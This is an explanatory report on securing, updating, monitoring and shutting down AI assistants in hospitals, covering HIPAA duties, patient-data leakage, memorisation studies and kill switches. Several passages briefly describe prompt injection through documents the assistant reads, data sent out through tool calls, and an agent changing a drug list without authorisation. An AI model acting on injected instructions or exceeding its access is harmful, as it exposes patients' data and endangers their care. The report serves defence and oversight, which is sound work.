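Data minimisation means sending only what the task needs. Session isolation keeps the text of one conversation out of every other conversation.

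### What HIPAA requires of hospitals and vendors

HIPAA binds hospitals and their "business associates", the companies that handle protected health information for them. A vendor whose model receives identifiable charts is normally a business associate, so the hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the vendor before sending it any charts. The BAA limits how the vendor may use and disclose the data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. The vendor must also bind its own subcontractors, such as a cloud company that runs the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes sample BAA language.

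HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits most uses of PHI to the minimum necessary. It exempts disclosures to clinicians for treatment, but a software company is not a clinician, so a hospital can't safely assume the exemption covers everything it sends to a model. For electronic PHI, the Security Rule requires hospitals and business associates to analyse their risks, control who can open the data and keep records of access.

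If someone discloses PHI in a way the Privacy Rule doesn't allow, the law presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the data. The hospital has to consider what the data were, who received them, whether anyone viewed them and how far it has since reduced the risk. The hospital must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. It must also report the breach to the government within that time if it affects 500 or more people, and it reports smaller breaches annually.

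In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require encryption and multi-factor login with few exceptions. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda now lists the proposal as a "long-term action", with final action projected 14 months later than before. The existing rule still applies, and Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that agenda dates are non-binding estimates. A hospital that waits for the final rule before adding these protections could wait for years.

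### Monument Health and unapproved tools

Monument Health, a health care organisation in South Dakota and Wyoming, discovered that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into OpenEvidence to support clinical decisions. OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Monument Health restricted access to the tool, and its chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) recounts the case, citing the health news site STAT.

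The article presents this as a privacy concern, not an established breach. Whether it was a breach depends largely on whether the text identified the patients and whether a business associate agreement (BAA) covered the physician's use. The number of records doesn't settle it. "Woman, 82, 58 kg, creatinine 1.9" might not identify anyone, but a hospital would find it much harder to defend a pasted note with a name and date of birth.

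A doctor could easily misjudge whether such use is allowed. A photograph accompanying *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) shows the words "HIPAA Compliant" under the search bar on OpenEvidence's homepage. A label like this describes the vendor's product, so the doctor can't learn from it whether the hospital has approved the tool or signed any agreement.

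The scale of use makes individual warnings a weak control. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports a *JAMA* study which found that OpenEvidence's monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Users averaged 39.5 queries each in June 2026, or nearly 28 million in total. If even one in a thousand contained identifiable details, that would be about 28,000 queries a month. OpenEvidence supplied the study's data and employs three of its authors.

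OpenEvidence reached these users by going directly to clinicians and avoiding hospital procurement (STAT, *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. ‘We’re not crazy monsters’*). In *Shadow AI*, the physician Harvey Castro says clinicians paste patient data into chatbots because chatbots are easier to reach than the hospital's approved AI tool. He gives the example of a busy shift at 3 a.m., when the approved tool is behind two logins and runs only on a desktop, while the chatbot on a phone opens with one tap.

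Blocking an unapproved tool doesn't make the approved one faster. The block works on the hospital's computers and network but not on a personal phone with its own data connection. If staff switch to their phones, the hospital can no longer count their visits to the site. A hospital that blocks a popular tool should therefore have an approved alternative ready the same day. It could then check whether use of the alternative rises. If it doesn't, staff are probably taking their questions elsewhere.

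### Hospitals that use OpenEvidence under contract

Other organisations provided the same tool through their own systems. Mount Sinai (2026) announced in March that its physicians, nurses and pharmacists would be able to open OpenEvidence within the EHR. The agreement did not give the company access to the health system's patient data, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), although a deeper integration could follow.

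Cedars-Sinai, in Los Angeles, went further in May with a version that links the literature to the patient's prior procedures, medications, allergies and other conditions, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Cedars-Sinai says OpenEvidence will use this information only to support decisions about individual patients and will not store it.

| Organisation | Access to OpenEvidence | Patient data |
|---|---|---|
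| Monument Health | Restricted after the discovery | A physician had entered information from over 100 records |
| Mount Sinai | Link inside the EHR | No access for the company under the March agreement |
| Cedars-Sinai | Systemwide, inside the EHR | The tool uses parts of the chart; the company does not store them |

The Cedars-Sinai arrangement can expand the hospital's exposure to cyberattack even if the vendor deletes everything after each session, because the data still travel over a new connection to another company's computers. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) claims that the arrangement does not expand this exposure, which is too strong. The hospital also needs audit rights to check the promise not to store data, since that promise comes from the parties to the contract.

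Hospitals may sign contracts for AI tools that their staff already use. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that NYU Langone formally integrated OpenEvidence only after clinicians had started using it on their own.

In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered every US health system and practice integration with any certified EHR. The offer has no licence or integration fees and includes a business associate agreement (BAA) with the institution, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). Small hospitals therefore no longer have the usual excuse for leaving doctors to use the tool without an agreement.

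But connecting the tool to the EHR may also increase the amount of patient data that leaves the hospital. The company reports that six months after launch, over 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai used context from the EHR. A doctor who once typed a patient's age and two diagnoses may now send a longer list automatically. The hospital can limit and log this data, whereas before it didn't know what was being sent, so the change is probably an improvement if the hospital actually sets the limits.

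A free tool needs as much review as a paid one. OpenEvidence makes its money from advertising, and Avvenire puts the company's expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400–500 million. A hospital's contract should specify whether questions or chart data can influence which advertisements a doctor sees.

### What a vendor keeps

After the doctor has read the answer, the vendor may keep the prompt in a log to investigate faults or misuse, copy the log to a backup, and show a sample to its staff. Answering a question doesn't change the model, so other users can't extract the patient's details from it unless the vendor later trains on the prompt or stores it where the system can search it. The contract should therefore cover training as well as storage, since a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days could train on them first.

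The longer a vendor keeps a hospital's prompts, the more a thief could take at once. A hospital that sends 2,000 prompts a day has 60,000 on the vendor's servers if the vendor keeps them for 30 days and 730,000 if it keeps them for a year. If the vendor keeps none, there is no log to steal, but the vendor can't help explain a wrong dose discovered a month later. The hospital can keep its own log for that purpose, as Duke does for Scout, but that log contains PHI and needs the same protection as patient charts.

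Data minimisation reduces the harm however long the vendor keeps the text. The apixaban assistant needs the patient's age, weight, creatinine and drug list, and the times of the measurements, but not her name. The hospital's software can send a random number in place of the name and keep the list that links the number to her chart. This works well for a task with fixed inputs. But the answer to a question such as "why did she stop her last anticoagulant?" could be in any of hundreds of notes, and nobody can say beforehand which ones the model needs.

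### Filtering prompts and answers

Data-loss prevention software scans each outgoing prompt for identifiers. Phone numbers and record numbers follow patterns that a program can find easily. Names are harder to detect because "Parkinson" could be a patient or a disease.

Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts, of which 500 contain identifiers. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

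| Prompts | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with identifiers | 475 | 25 |
| 9,500 clean | 190 | 9,310 |

The filter misses 25 prompts with identifiers. It blocks 665 prompts, but 190 of them are clean, so 29% of its blocks are mistakes. As with sepsis alerts, that share rises as real cases become rarer. If better training reduced the number of prompts with identifiers to 50, about four in five blocks would be mistakes.

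The 25 missed prompts are unlikely to be a random sample, because a filter tends to miss unusual descriptions. Some of these, such as "the mayor's mother", may identify a person as surely as a name.

Blocking a prompt can still lead to a leak if the doctor retypes it on a personal phone. If doctors do this with one in ten of the 475 blocked prompts, about 48 prompts with identifiers leave that way, almost twice as many as the filter missed. It may be safer to replace the identifier with a neutral word and send the rest, so that the doctor still gets an answer. The hospital can also vary the rule by destination, allowing identifiers in a tool under a BAA when the task needs them but never in a public chatbot.

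Answers need a different filter, because the doctor is entitled to see the name of the patient whose chart is open. This filter checks for identifiers that belong to anyone else. It can detect another patient's record number, but it would miss another patient's creatinine of 1.1, because that value could belong to anyone. To catch that, the software has to check which chart each passage came from before adding it to the prompt.

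### Why removing a name may not anonymise a record

Suppose a hospital serves 100,000 people, and 300 of them are women aged 82. If one in ten of these women has atrial fibrillation, that leaves 30. If only one of the 30 was admitted last week, then "woman, 82, atrial fibrillation, admitted last week" describes only her. A neighbour who saw the ambulance could recognise her and learn whatever else the text contains.

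HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. Under "safe harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most locations smaller than a state, and dates more specific than the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under "expert determination", a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small. Removing only the name does not satisfy safe harbor. In the example, removing the admission date as well would leave 30 possible women, and removing the location would leave far more.

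Free text is the hardest part of a record to de-identify, because a note may say that the patient used to be the mayor. A long record can also identify a patient even if it contains only codes. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, used de-identified records from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. In one test, they used the shortest opening stretch of each patient's record that matched no other patient's in the training set. Someone would need to know those events to recognise the patient, but a relative or an insurer might know many of them.

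De-identification can also remove information the model needs. The apixaban check requires a creatinine result less than 48 hours old, so deleting every date would disable it. Replacing "3 March" with "yesterday" keeps the interval and hides the calendar date, although a reader who knows when the doctor asked the question can work out the date.

### Keeping one patient's data out of another's answer

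If a hospital puts every patient's notes into one searchable index, a question about apixaban will match notes on thousands of people. The software should restrict the search to the open chart before running it, as Medi-Gemma, the wound-care prototype, does. If the software searches everything and discards other patients' passages afterwards, one fault in the discarding step exposes those passages.

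The search should also run with the doctor's own access rights. Many assistants connect to the EHR through a single service account that can open every chart, because that is simpler to set up. The assistant then has to enforce the restrictions itself, and if it fails to, a ward doctor may see a psychiatric note that the EHR would have blocked.

Even the doctor's own access rights can be too broad for an assistant. Hospitals often let doctors open almost any chart, since a patient may collapse on any ward, and rely on logs to deter snooping. Opening 500 charts by hand to find out who has HIV would take days and leave an obvious trail, but an assistant with the same rights might answer in one query. This is a good reason to limit the apixaban assistant to the chart the doctor has open.

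Patient data can also leak when one conversation covers two patients. Suppose a doctor asks about the 82-year-old, then opens the next patient's chart and keeps typing in the same window. The first patient's creatinine is still in the prompt, and the model may use it for the second patient's dose. That would be a privacy fault and could make the dose wrong. Session isolation prevents this by starting an empty conversation whenever the chart changes. If the software reuses stored answers to save time, it also needs to label each one with the patient and the user, or the next person to ask the same question could receive somebody else's answer.

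The hospital can test these safeguards by planting fake records in a copy of the system. A tester creates an invented patient with a unique detail, such as an allergy to a drug that doesn't exist, and places it in a chart that ward doctors can't open. The tester then logs in as a ward doctor and tries to extract the detail by asking about the patient by name, bed number and symptoms. Because the detail appears nowhere else, a program can search thousands of answers for it without anyone reading them.

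Cross-patient test queries should cover ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate attacks, such as when two patients share a surname, a clerk has merged two charts, or a doctor has two windows open. If 1,000 varied queries produce no leak, the true leak rate for such queries could still be about 0.3%. At 10,000 similar queries a week, that rate would mean about 30 leaks a week.

### Data sent through connected tools

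An assistant that can search the web or call other programs can include patient data in what it sends them. If a doctor asks about a rare side effect, the assistant might search for "82-year-old woman, Rapid City, apixaban, pemphigus". The search company would receive that description, and the doctor would see only the answer. An attacker can cause the same transfer deliberately by injecting an instruction into text the assistant reads.

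The hospital can keep a short list of tools the assistant may call and specify which fields each one may receive. A literature search needs the drug and the side effect but not the patient's city or exact age. The program that makes the call should enforce these limits, because a model with the whole chart in its prompt may send fields the tool shouldn't receive. If a tool does need PHI, the company that provides it needs to be covered by the chain of BAAs.

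Contracts don't prevent misuse by an organisation that already has a connection. KFF Health News' *Health Records System Epic Launches Lawsuit Over Illegally Accessed Files* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EHR supplier Epic sued the health information network Health Gorilla and several of its clients, alleging that they improperly accessed nearly 300,000 patient records. The lawsuit doesn't concern an AI assistant. But if Epic is right, the records left through a network that exists to share them, so a hospital should count how many charts are opened through each connection and ask about any sudden increase.

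### What a trained model remembers about patients

A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later. EHR access rights do not prevent this, because they control who can open a chart, and the memorised information is in the model itself. This matters most to hospitals that train or tune a model on their own records.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV to predict the next codes in a patient's record. They gave it part of a record with any code for a sensitive condition removed, and measured how well it predicted that condition. As in the sepsis studies, an AUC of 0.5 means guessing.

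| Sensitive condition | AUC from basic demographics | AUC from the first 50 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The increase doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model should predict HIV more often when it is given a laboratory result that is common in HIV, as a doctor would. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts, although the prompt showed little besides a history of falls and a short emergency visit. To test such cases, they changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the prediction vanish, the model may have memorised one person's data. In the two examples they show, similar ages gave similar predictions, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern.

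They also tried membership inference, an attack to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The model's scores for 10,000 records from the training and test groups overlapped so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

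Stibbe and colleagues found a cleaner way to distinguish memorization from medical knowledge. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records and trained a model on the labeled records. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so a model that predicts its training patients' labels better than chance must have memorized something about them. Such planted items are called canaries.

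| Model | AUC for patients in training | AUC for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full model, at its best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Model overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The full model memorised a little about its patients as a group, but too little for its answer about any one patient to be reliable. The overtrained model shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. It also shows the risk a hospital takes if it trains a model for a long time on a small set of records.

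In another test, Stibbe and colleagues prompted the model with the unique opening of a record and counted how often it went on to produce a diagnosis of depression. For patients who had depression, it did so in 16.4% of attempts when their records were in the training data and 16.8% when they were not, which is no measurable difference. However, the prompts were deliberately short, and the diagnosis can come much later in a record, beyond the text the model generated. The random labels may also understate how well a model memorizes a real diagnosis, because each label appeared only once, while a diagnosis may recur at every visit.

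Results for free text are much worse. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open LLM, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices. Ronaghi and colleagues asked what someone could extract using facts that an outsider might plausibly know. Earlier work, such as *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), gave the attacker the beginning of a note.

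Public details such as age, marital status and occupation revealed almost nothing, and the model did no better than chance on sensitive diagnoses. When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor's name and practice location, the model reproduced text from that patient's notes in 95.9% of outputs, drawing on 2.81 different notes on average. A family member could find most of those prompt details in an appointment reminder. Given these details, the model identified patients who had had an abortion with an AUC of 0.91 and those with HIV with an AUC of 0.82.

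The 95.9% figure overstates the harm somewhat. The researchers counted any run of 30 matching tokens, and 36% of the matching text was boilerplate such as "negative for chest pain". They also trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to estimate an upper limit on the harm. But the remaining 64% of the matching text could reveal clinical information, and the figures for HIV and abortion don't depend on exact wording.

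The models in the two 2026 studies differ in too many ways to show why one leaked so much more. Stibbe and colleagues used de-identified codes and a model with 49.5 million parameters, while Ronaghi and colleagues used notes containing names and a model about 180 times as large. Repetition probably contributes, because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. Deleting exact duplicates before training won't solve this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that standard deduplication leaves near-duplicates in place.

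A hospital that wants an assistant to answer questions about individual patients should therefore keep patient facts in the record and retrieve them when an authorised doctor asks. If it trains a model on notes, it should de-identify them, plant canaries and repeat Ronaghi and colleagues' test with the details from its own appointment reminders. A model that fails this test needs the same access limits as its training notes, including when a vendor asks for a copy.

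## How does a hospital secure, update and switch off a model?

An AI assistant logs in to the EHR much as staff do, so it needs its own access limits. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) compares an AI agent with too much access to a compromised insider. This guide covers AI that hospitals buy, and the Council's governance guide, published a month later, covers AI in general. Both guides offer expert advice and do not report measured results.

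### Access, separation and integrity

| Control | For the apixaban assistant | Failure it prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The software logs in under its own name, never a doctor's | Nobody can tell whether a doctor or the software opened a chart |
| Least privilege (only the access the task needs) | It can read the open chart and one guideline, and can't write orders | An injected instruction changes an order |
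| Network separation | Its server can reach only the EHR connection and the guideline library; testing runs on other servers | An intruder moves on to other systems, or a test changes live advice |
| Encryption | Data are unreadable without a key, on disks and in transit | A thief reads a stolen disk or intercepted traffic |
| Signed model files | The server refuses a file without a valid signature | Someone swaps or alters the model |
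| Rate limits | Each user can ask 20 questions an hour | A thief with a stolen password copies thousands of charts |
| Logs | The system stores each question, its inputs and the answer | Investigators can't reconstruct a recommendation |

The EHR should check the assistant's own rights as well as the doctor's, so that a doctor's right to prescribe doesn't pass to the assistant. The governance guide also says that the assistant must not be able to change its own permissions, and that its login keys should expire. It recommends single-task keys where possible, because a thief can do little with an expired key.

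The rate limit matters because software can copy charts quickly. In an eight-hour night, a program with a stolen password could copy 28,800 charts at one a second, but only 160 under a limit of 20 an hour. A pharmacist who checks a whole ward's orders may need a higher limit. Encryption would not stop this copying, because the EHR decrypts the charts for anyone who logs in.

### What the log must hold

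Suppose the 82-year-old took 5 mg of apixaban twice daily and bled three weeks later. The log has to hold the text and values as they were when the assistant answered, because investigators can't find out what happened by asking it the same question again. Its answers can vary, and the chart may have changed since, for example if a nurse corrected the weight.

| Entry | In the apixaban case | What investigators can learn |
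|---|---|---|
| People and time | The doctor's and assistant's accounts, the patient's number, the date and time | Who saw the advice, and when |
| Question | The doctor's exact words | Whether the question suggested an answer |
| Values from the record | Age, weight, creatinine and drug list, with units and dates | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
| Retrieved text | The guideline passage and referral letter, with their versions | Whether a document contained a false or hidden instruction |
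| Versions | Model, settings, standing instructions, search index and dose-checking program | Whether anything had changed |
| Answer | The full text, including "5 mg twice daily" | What the model wrote |
| Dose check | The rule's result, and the message on the screen | Whether the check failed, or the doctor overrode it |
| Human decisions | The doctor's response and final order, any reason given, and the pharmacist's review | How the dose reached the patient |

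These entries help investigators distinguish errors that look the same on screen. A three-year-old weight and an old creatinine point to stale data. If the values were right but the letter contained a hidden line, the likely cause is injection. If the values and documents were both sound, the model probably made a reasoning error or agreed with a leading question.

The governance guide recommends keeping these logs as long as the medical record if the output informed a clinical decision. It also recommends keeping every model version the hospital has used, with its settings and prompts. A hospital that uses a vendor's hosted model doesn't have the model file, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep it. The assistant's account should be able to add log entries but not edit or delete them, so that an intruder who takes over the account can't erase the evidence.

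### An update, step by step

In this example, the vendor offers a new version of the LLM behind the apixaban assistant.

1. The vendor gives notice. The sample contract in the third-party guide requires release notes at least 30 days before an update.
2. The hospital records the current version of every component in the log table and saves what it would need to restore them.
3. IT staff install the update on a separate test system. They check connections, access rights and security settings, because an update can reset settings to their defaults.
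4. Pharmacists retest the assistant with the fixed questions and with recent cases from the hospital's own wards. Older cases might not reflect current patients or laboratory methods.
5. Analysts compare the new version with the old one, case by case.
6. The AI committee approves or rejects any change that could alter clinical advice. A manager can approve routine patches.
7. One ward uses the new version before the rest of the hospital does.
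8. If the new version causes problems, IT staff restore the old one.

The comparison in step 5 should cover more than the total score. Suppose the old version gives the right dose for 380 of 400 recent orders and the new version for 384, because it corrects ten old mistakes but makes six new ones. If all six involve patients on an interacting antifungal, the hospital should reject the update despite the higher total. The governance guide says that a material decline in any measure should halt an update, but this works only if the hospital has decided in advance to measure such groups separately.

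For step 7, a silent trial can come first if the risk warrants it. Suppose the ward then asks 60 questions in two weeks. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is 95% if 5% of the new version's answers are dangerous, but only 26% if 0.5% are. A staged release therefore exposes frequent faults while few patients are at risk, provided someone reviews the answers.

Rollback in step 8 means restoring the old model together with the instructions, index and settings it ran with. The old model with the new instructions would be an untested third version. The third-party guide recommends a shortened retest even after a full rollback, because other hospital systems may have changed in the meantime. Rollback fixes only the faults that the update introduced. If a laboratory changed its units in the same week, for example, the old sepsis model will misread the results too.

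Security patches can't always wait 30 days, because attackers may already know about the weakness. The guide suggests 72 hours' notice for these patches. The hospital can check the security settings and run the fixed questions during that time, and finish the full comparison after release.

For regulated devices, the FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the maker introduce specified changes after the device is on sale. A hospital should ask what the plan covers, since FDA authorisation doesn't replace a local retest.

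### When a vendor changes the model without notice

None of these steps can start if the hospital doesn't know about the update. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can switch versions without the hospital noticing.

The contract should name the exact version and forbid the vendor to replace it without the hospital's agreement. The third-party guide supplies most of the other terms:

- Release notes at least 30 days before a planned update
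- Installation on the hospital's test system before live use
- The hospital's approval for changes to the model's architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections
- The right to delay or reject an update that fails the hospital's tests
- The vendor's help with returning to the earlier version

A sample clause in the governance guide has the vendor report material changes to AI components "within 30 days of" the change, so a hospital could learn of a new model a month after it started answering questions. At 100 questions a week, doctors could have received more than 400 answers by then. The guide also calls for advance notice of material model updates, so the contract should state that replacing the underlying model counts as one.

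A hospital with the right to reject updates can still lose its model, because many vendors rent their LLM from another company, which may withdraw it. The third-party guide advises hospitals to negotiate 12 to 18 months' notice before a product ends, but warns that an underlying model can become unavailable for reasons outside the vendor's control. A vendor can't promise more notice than it receives, so the hospital should ask how long the other company has agreed to support the current version. The hospital will need to fully retest the replacement.

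A vendor may also break the contract, which is one reason to keep running the weekly fixed questions. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all these terms. The governance guide's minimum clauses for small hospitals include notice, change logs and the right to defer or roll back material changes. If a vendor refuses even those, the hospital could limit the tool to tasks where a fixed rule checks every answer.

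### Inventories and shared dependence

A hospital can manage updates only for the AI it knows about. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health, in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in production and adds 12 or more a month. Inova used to track them in spreadsheets. Mount Sinai has more than 100 live uses of AI, about a third of them developed in-house. Both now use a commercial platform that combines the inventory with approvals and monitoring.

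A supplier's routine update can also add AI features to software the hospital already has. The third-party guide suggests searching software inventories and network records for signs of AI services. Hospitals can compare their list of medical devices with the FDA's list of AI-enabled products.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the components inside a product, including the underlying model and its version, the sources of any fine-tuning data, software libraries, hosting companies and subcontractors. It can show what a hospital's tools have in common, which product names alone don't. The governance guide recommends that hospitals require an AIBOM from vendors of high- and critical-risk systems, updated at each material release.

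Suppose a hospital buys its dose assistant, chart search and discharge-summary writer from three vendors. It seems to have spread its risk, but the AIBOMs may show that all three products run on the same LLM. A sample contract in the third-party guide promises 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of unplanned downtime in a 30-day month. If the products failed independently, all three would almost never be down together. With a shared LLM, they could all be down for the same 43 minutes. (Uptime measures only whether a service responds. A model that gives wrong doses all month could still score 100%.)

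Shared mistakes may be more dangerous than a shared outage because they are harder to notice. A doctor might use the chart search to check the dose assistant's answer and treat agreement between the two tools as independent confirmation. Failures can also spread between tools that use different models. In the governance guide's example, a failed triage agent disrupts the software for managing beds and staffing.

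The governance guide recommends diversification where feasible. But a small hospital may struggle to manage the separate tests, contract and updates that a second LLM needs. It would probably gain more from a written fallback procedure that works without any model.

### When to switch a model off

The governance guide sorts AI incidents into six categories and gives an invented example of each. The first steps in the table are suggestions based on the likely harm.

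| Category | Example in the guide | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | A sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60 | Start manual screening, then decide whether to keep the model on |
| Model compromise | Prompt injection makes a clinical chatbot give harmful advice | Switch it off and save the logs |
| Data poisoning | A corrupted laboratory feed makes a diagnostic model less accurate | Disconnect the feed and withhold results that depend on it |
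| Privacy breach | An LLM reproduces patient identifiers from its training data | Switch it off and assess the breach |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | An agent that handles insurers' approvals changes the hospital's drug list | Revoke its access and reverse the changes |
| Supply chain compromise | A weakness in one underlying model affects four clinical tools | Find every tool that uses the model |

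Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. The model misses 15 of every 100 at a sensitivity of 0.85 and 40 at 0.60. In a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a week, a fault that lowered sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.60 for five weeks would mean 25 more missed patients.

Switching the model off would stop it from flagging the other 60. Whether that is better depends on how many patients staff recognise without an alert. If the model's sensitivity is *s* and staff recognise a share *u* of the patients it misses, the total share recognised is

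*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*,

assuming that staff act on every alert. Suppose staff have come to rely on the model and notice only a quarter of the patients it misses. The table compares this with three alternatives, using invented recognition rates.

| Situation | Patients recognised, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on, staff relying on it | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Model off, staff out of practice at screening | 50 |
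| Model off, staff well practised at screening | 80 |
| Faulty model on, and out-of-practice staff screen everyone it doesn't flag | 60 + 20 = 80 |

In this example, switching the model off helps if staff are well practised and does harm if they aren't. The governance guide calls staff's loss of ability "skill atrophy" and warns that it makes the manual fallback worse over time. The last option is a way to keep patients safe while staff investigate, although nurses may also struggle to recognise the patients the model misses.

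Keeping a faulty model on is reasonable only if the hospital understands the fault. If someone has tampered with the model, or the data feed is still changing, the model's sensitivity could be far below 0.60 by the next day. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which led the University of Michigan to switch off its sepsis model.

The decision is easier for the apixaban assistant. A doctor can look up the dose on the label in a minute or two, so a mistaken shutdown does little harm, while a wrong dose on the screen may mislead someone. The hospital should switch the assistant off first and investigate afterwards.

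The third-party guide advises hospitals to suspend a system when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running. It is better to plan for this before launch. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. Planning early also lets a hospital reject a product that it can't disable without losing other functions. The governance guide's basic questionnaire asks every vendor to confirm that the customer can disable or bypass the system safely.

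### Who stops it, and what staff use instead

A written plan should state which events require a shutdown and which only require an investigation. For the apixaban assistant, shutdown events might include a wrong dose that reached a patient, another patient's details in an answer, an unapproved model version, and a dose check that has stopped responding. A rise in overrides might only require a pharmacist to review some answers. The governance guide's template leaves the threshold for a fall in accuracy as "X%", so each hospital has to choose its own.

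The plan also has to name someone who is on duty. The third-party guide makes the chief information officer and the tool's "business owner" accountable for rollback, but both may be unavailable at 3 a.m. The governance guide requires more than one person to authorise high-impact shutdowns, which guards against malicious or mistaken shutdowns but takes time. A sensible compromise would let the on-call pharmacist stop the dose assistant without a second person's approval, but require a senior clinician and an IT specialist to agree before anyone stops the sepsis model. Restarting either tool could always require two people.

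A hospital can sometimes respond to a problem without shutting the whole system down. The third-party guide describes a graduated response, which begins with slowing requests and moves on to restricting inputs or outputs, removing some functions and finally shutting the system down. If an attack came through a referral letter, for instance, the hospital could stop the assistant from reading outside documents while staff investigate.

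To shut the assistant down completely, IT staff remove its button from the EHR, block its connection and revoke its account. Removing the button alone could leave it working in windows that are already open. If the assistant is an agent partway through a series of actions, staff need to interrupt it and hold any unfinished actions for a person to review. They should also save the model version, settings and logs before anyone tries a repair, which could destroy this evidence.

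Clinicians need to know at once when the tool is off, because a sepsis model that has stopped running looks the same to a nurse as one that has found no sepsis. The EHR should show a message such as "Sepsis alerts off since 14:10. Screen patients by hand."

If nurses manually screened 300 inpatients three times a day, at two minutes per check, they would have 30 more hours of work a day. Under the governance guide, hospitals should estimate the effect of losing each system for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Every system in a critical workflow must also have a written fallback that is tested at least once a year and that staff have shown they can carry out. Only a live drill would show whether nurses can complete the checks on time, though a discussion around a table could reveal a missing phone number.

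The hospital also depends on the vendor to report faults promptly. The governance guide gives vendors up to 72 hours to report a compromised model, while the third-party guide suggests 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. In a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a week, about nine patients would develop sepsis in 72 hours, and the faulty model would miss about two more of them than a working one. Hospitals should ask vendors for the shorter period for any tool that affects urgent care.

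### Finding affected patients and restarting

Investigators first work out when the fault began and which patients it could have affected. For the apixaban assistant, they search the log for every answer from the faulty version, recalculate each dose with the label's formula, and compare the result with the patient's current order. Suppose they find 140 answers, and nine patients' current orders have the wrong dose. Pharmacists can contact those nine patients' doctors the same day and review the other records afterwards.

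Missed sepsis is harder to trace because the affected patients had no alert. Analysts have to run a working version of the model on every hospital stay from the period when the model was faulty and look for patients it would have flagged. They also need to search for later diagnoses of sepsis, because the working version misses some cases too.

Before a tool goes back into use, the governance guide requires the hospital to find and fix the cause of the incident, then retest the model against its original benchmarks and on data from the incident period. Clinicians must check whether affected patients need follow-up care. The hospital should reassess the tool's risk rating and record what it learned.

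The incident period may contain too few cases for a convincing retest. If the repaired sepsis model catches 17 of 20 cases, its measured sensitivity is 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. The lower end is barely above the faulty model's sensitivity. With 85 of 100 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.91. A hospital with only 20 cases could add some from before the incident, or restart the model on a few wards while nurses there continue manual screening.

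## How much protection do the safeguards give together?

Every safeguard around a hospital's model misses some harmful advice, so the usual remedy is to combine several. Abtahi, for example, proposes four layers of defence against poisoned data: monitoring, active defences, governance and system design. Combining layers makes the model much safer only if they tend to miss different cases.

### Three checks on one recommendation

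Suppose a hospital runs three checks on every recommendation its assistant makes. With invented numbers, the first check misses 30% of harmful recommendations, the second 20% and the third 40%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.024,

or 2.4%. Independence means that a recommendation that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

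Suppose instead that the second check misses 60% of what the first one missed, and the third misses 80% of what both missed. The share is now

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144,

or 14.4%, which is six times as high.

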